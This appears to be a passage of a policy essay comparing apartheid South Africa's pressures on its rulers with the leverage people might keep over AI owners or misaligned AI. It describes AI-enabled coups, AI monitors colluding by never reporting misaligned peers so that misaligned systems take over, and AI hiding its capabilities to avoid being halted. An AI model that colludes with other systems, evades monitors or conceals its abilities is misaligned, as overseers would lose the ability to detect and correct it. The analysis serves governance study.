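Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described future AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the AI itself or the company that owns the data center would rule that country. The pressures that worked on the National Party would affect these two rulers differently.

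If the owners rule, a general strike like that of August 1992 would fail once machines did nearly all the work. Before then, the last people who could run a power station or repair chip-making equipment might have more leverage than any gold miner had. But they would have to act together. Mohseni shows that if several groups can each supply what the owners need, competition drives each group down to what it would get without a deal. They might also bargain only for themselves. COSATU demanded the vote for people without jobs, but many of its members were supporting unemployed relatives.

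Consumer boycotts would weaken for a related reason. The shoppers of Port Elizabeth had wages that white shopkeepers wanted. The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) points out that demand in an automated economy could come from exports, government purchases, credit or payments to households. If households lived on such payments, boycotters would be withholding money that the rulers had given them. They could still hurt one company by buying from its competitor.

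Foreign credit would probably matter for longer, because data centers are expensive and few countries can make advanced chips. A ruling group that had to borrow money or import chips would have to consider what lenders and suppliers wanted. But the banks that left South Africa in 1985 mainly feared losing their money, and they never insisted on votes for Africans. A government whose factories kept running during a general strike would look like a safe borrower. Foreign governments could also hack or bomb the country's data centers, but they would do so to protect themselves, and its subjects might gain nothing.

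Gavin Relly flew to Zambia because unrest threatened a business he could not move. The owner of an automated mine would have less to fear from unrest and so less reason to make such a trip. *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. Other executives, legislators and engineers could still defect, and they would have good reason to, because plotters who no longer needed workers would not need most of their partners either. They could expose the plan or refuse to help with it, but only while the plotters still needed their help.

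*AI-enabled coups* also notes that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants. South Africa's army stayed loyal to the end, so mutiny did not bring down apartheid, but many uprisings elsewhere have succeeded because soldiers would not shoot. Rulers with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to shoot. They also would not need to recruit their security forces from the population they were policing, whereas the apartheid state had to.

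Armed resistance is the only pressure on this list that never depended on the economy needing the participants' labor, so it could remain possible after AI replaces human workers. It enters Mohseni's condition through *γ*. But MK won no clear concession even though the government had to rely on human informers and policemen, and AI could watch far more people than they did.

### If AI systems hold power themselves

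Misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, might take power directly or inherit it from people who used them to seize it. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* explains that anyone who takes over a country with AI has to trust the AI to do it, and will not easily find people to keep the AI under control.

People could still strike effectively while AI systems needed them to mine metals, make chips and repair power lines. Once robots could do this work, people would be in a worse position than Black South Africans ever were, because white employers needed Black workers alive. Mohseni mentions horses and mules, whose numbers in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

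Customers could abandon a product whose AI behaved badly. Mohseni counts this among the sanctions that can stop misaligned versions from spreading, but it works only if customers notice the bad behavior and the system depends on their money.

The nearest equivalent of foreign credit would be control over computing power. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that an AI agent cannot run without it. The paper proposes "algorithmic corporations", which people would own and AI agents would manage. If such a corporation broke the law, a court could take its money or computing power, so even an agent with no respect for the law would have a reason to obey. Like the banks' hold over South Africa, this leverage depends on the agent continuing to need something it does not control. It would end if AI systems gained control of the data centers or the courts.

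Elite defection and mutiny would both have to come from other AI systems. A soldier may refuse to fire because he has relatives in the crowd, but an AI system would refuse only if its training had given it a reason to. Mohseni's model shows how loyalty to people could collapse. Suppose aligned systems leave people 10 percent of resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing. Monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate 60 percent of what those hold, an average loss of 30 percent. Misaligned systems then lose more to confiscation than they gain by leaving people nothing, so they die out. But if the monitors are AI systems too, and the misaligned ones never report each other, detection falls as misalignment spreads. In this example, once more than two-thirds of the systems are misaligned, they take over completely.

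People could also try to destroy data centers, but they would have to damage enough of them to disrupt AI systems that could run copies elsewhere. They would probably also suffer far more from the fighting than their opponents would.

With no leverage left, everything would depend on how much weight the AI gave to human welfare. Mohseni puts this weight on a scale from 0 to 1 and shows that at full independence it must be at least:

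*κx* / (*κx* + *b*)

Here *κ* is the AI's capability and *b* is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model's units. If people need 10 percent of resources, the minimum weight the AI must place on human welfare is 0.61 when *κ* is 10 and 0.99 when *κ* is 1,000. Because the units are arbitrary, only the increase matters, not the exact values. The weight approaches 1 only if the AI can always find a use for more resources, and an AI with modest goals would need to care much less about people. The National Party, by contrast, did not have to care about Black South Africans at all to negotiate with them.

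### Votes, useful jobs and slow change

Votes and laws can outlast the economic need for people's work. South Africans without jobs have kept the vote since 1994, and the state pays many of them grants. But that state still depends on other people's work and taxes, so it has not experienced anything like full automation. Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had no leverage. Enforcement would depend either on another AI system, in which case that system's concern for people would matter, or on a constraint inside the AI, which is a kind of alignment. Developers might succeed in building such constraints, and if AI systems reliably refused illegal orders, a constitution could restrain their owners better than it restrained P. W. Botha's police.

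Others doubt that people will stop being useful. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, argues that the supply of AI is limited, so there may be well-paid work for people even if AI is better at everything. Mohseni replies that what people contribute must also be worth more than the share they need to live on. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) predicts that the strongest demand for human work will come from rich buyers who value it as a mark of status, and from institutions that need a person to be accountable. Serving the rich gives workers little leverage, and in South Africa it was never domestic servants' strikes that frightened the government. An official whose signature the law requires has more power, because they can refuse to sign.

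Replacement may also be slow or incomplete. South Africa's mines, farms and factories were already shedding unskilled workers when the unions were at their strongest, and in the earlier made-up calculation the rulers still settled when half of production no longer needed the excluded group. New kinds of work might also keep appearing, so that the dependence on human labor never ends. This seems to me the best of the three objections for the next several years, but it is a prediction about technology, and AI companies are spending heavily to make replacement faster and more complete.

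An AI with no need for people might leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then be no worse off than before. But an AI that sought more land and energy could harm people without violence, by outbidding them for those resources.

### What could take the place of a strike

Taxing automated companies and giving everyone an income is the most familiar remedy. Kulveit and colleagues object that this relies entirely on the state continuing to serve people it no longer needs. The Korea Times similarly argues that people living on a stipend, unlike wage earners, have no labor to withhold.

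Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on what AI companies bill for tokens, the small pieces of text used to measure their models' work. The revenue would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so poorer countries without data centers would benefit too. Because companies could underreport their use, the firms that rent out computing power would check it. They would first try to verify the token count from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system.

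The token tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. That suits an economy in which people still do most of the buying, but if automated companies traded mainly with one another, most of their business would escape the tax. Even a well-designed token tax would raise money without giving anyone the power to stop production.

A proposal for citizen-held computing keys is meant to supply that power. The state would give each person a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease out. If keys controlled half of all computing, divided equally, and a fifth of the population refused to use theirs, a tenth of the country's computing would stop, much as a strike stops a factory.

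The scheme would share the weaknesses of a strike. A person with no other income would need to lease out their key every month, just as Durban's strikers went back to work within days because they had no savings. Holders of millions of identical keys would also compete with one another, so they would need something like a union to get a good price. Most seriously, the owners could build new data centers that didn't require the keys, so the scheme would work only if the law covered new chips and somebody could still enforce it.

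*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that researchers, journalists and other producers of information should bargain together over the use of that information in AI. Bargaining together gives them leverage now, but that leverage would fade if AI systems no longer needed new human material to learn from.

One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that the public hold governing stakes in powerful AI companies. A voting share is better than a dividend because it gives the holder some control, though it still depends on a court to enforce it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, cautions that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth it created.

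### What developers and states still need in 2026

People still build the data centers, run the chip factories and serve in the armies, and governments still get most of their revenue by taxing what people earn and spend. Office work is changing faster. Early in 2026, Arbel and colleagues cited AI systems that completed programming tasks an expert would need nearly five hours to finish, and the systems have improved since. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, as well as testing what AI can do.

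The clearest evidence of leverage in 2026 concerns land. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of AI projects worth billions of dollars. In These Times' *All You Fascists Bound to Lose* cites a Gallup survey which found that more than 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area. Brookings also reports that technology leaders are putting tens of millions of dollars into political committees, which suggests they still think voters and lawmakers can stop them.

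These residents are withholding permission to build, so their leverage does not depend on having a job. Like the Port Elizabeth boycott, it works best against local targets, since a company that one county turns away can try another. It would grow if many places made the same demand and weaken as companies finished the data centers they needed.

### Whether guarantees must come first

*Liberty by Design* warns that citizens may have no power left to repair their government if they wait until strong AI arrives. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose their reason to do so. Mohseni makes the argument more precise by using the same commitment problem that worried white South Africans in 1990.

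Suppose people now receive 40 units of wealth a year and could still halt the development of more independent AI. Continued development would create enough wealth for them to receive 60 and for the other side to gain too. But once the other side no longer needed them, it would offer only 10. People who foresee this will halt development, and neither side will gain. A binding promise of 60 would solve the problem, but it would have to bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. And if people halt every AI that looks too capable, even a well-meaning AI has a reason to hide what it can do, so Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

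The South African settlement suggests that a guarantee won early can fail once the side that gave it no longer needs the people it protects. The National Party held its guaranteed cabinet seats for only a few years, while the property clause has lasted, probably because later governments still needed property owners' investment. A promise to share the wealth from AI would be in danger once those who made it could break it without losing anything. People would be safer if they kept control of something those who made the promise still needed, such as computing power.

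Acting early is also risky, because nobody knows yet which jobs AI will take or how quickly. A badly designed tax or licensing rule could delay useful medicines and cheaper services without protecting anyone's vote. But governments can amend a bad tax more easily than workers can regain lost leverage, which South Africa's gold miners struggled to do in the 1990s.
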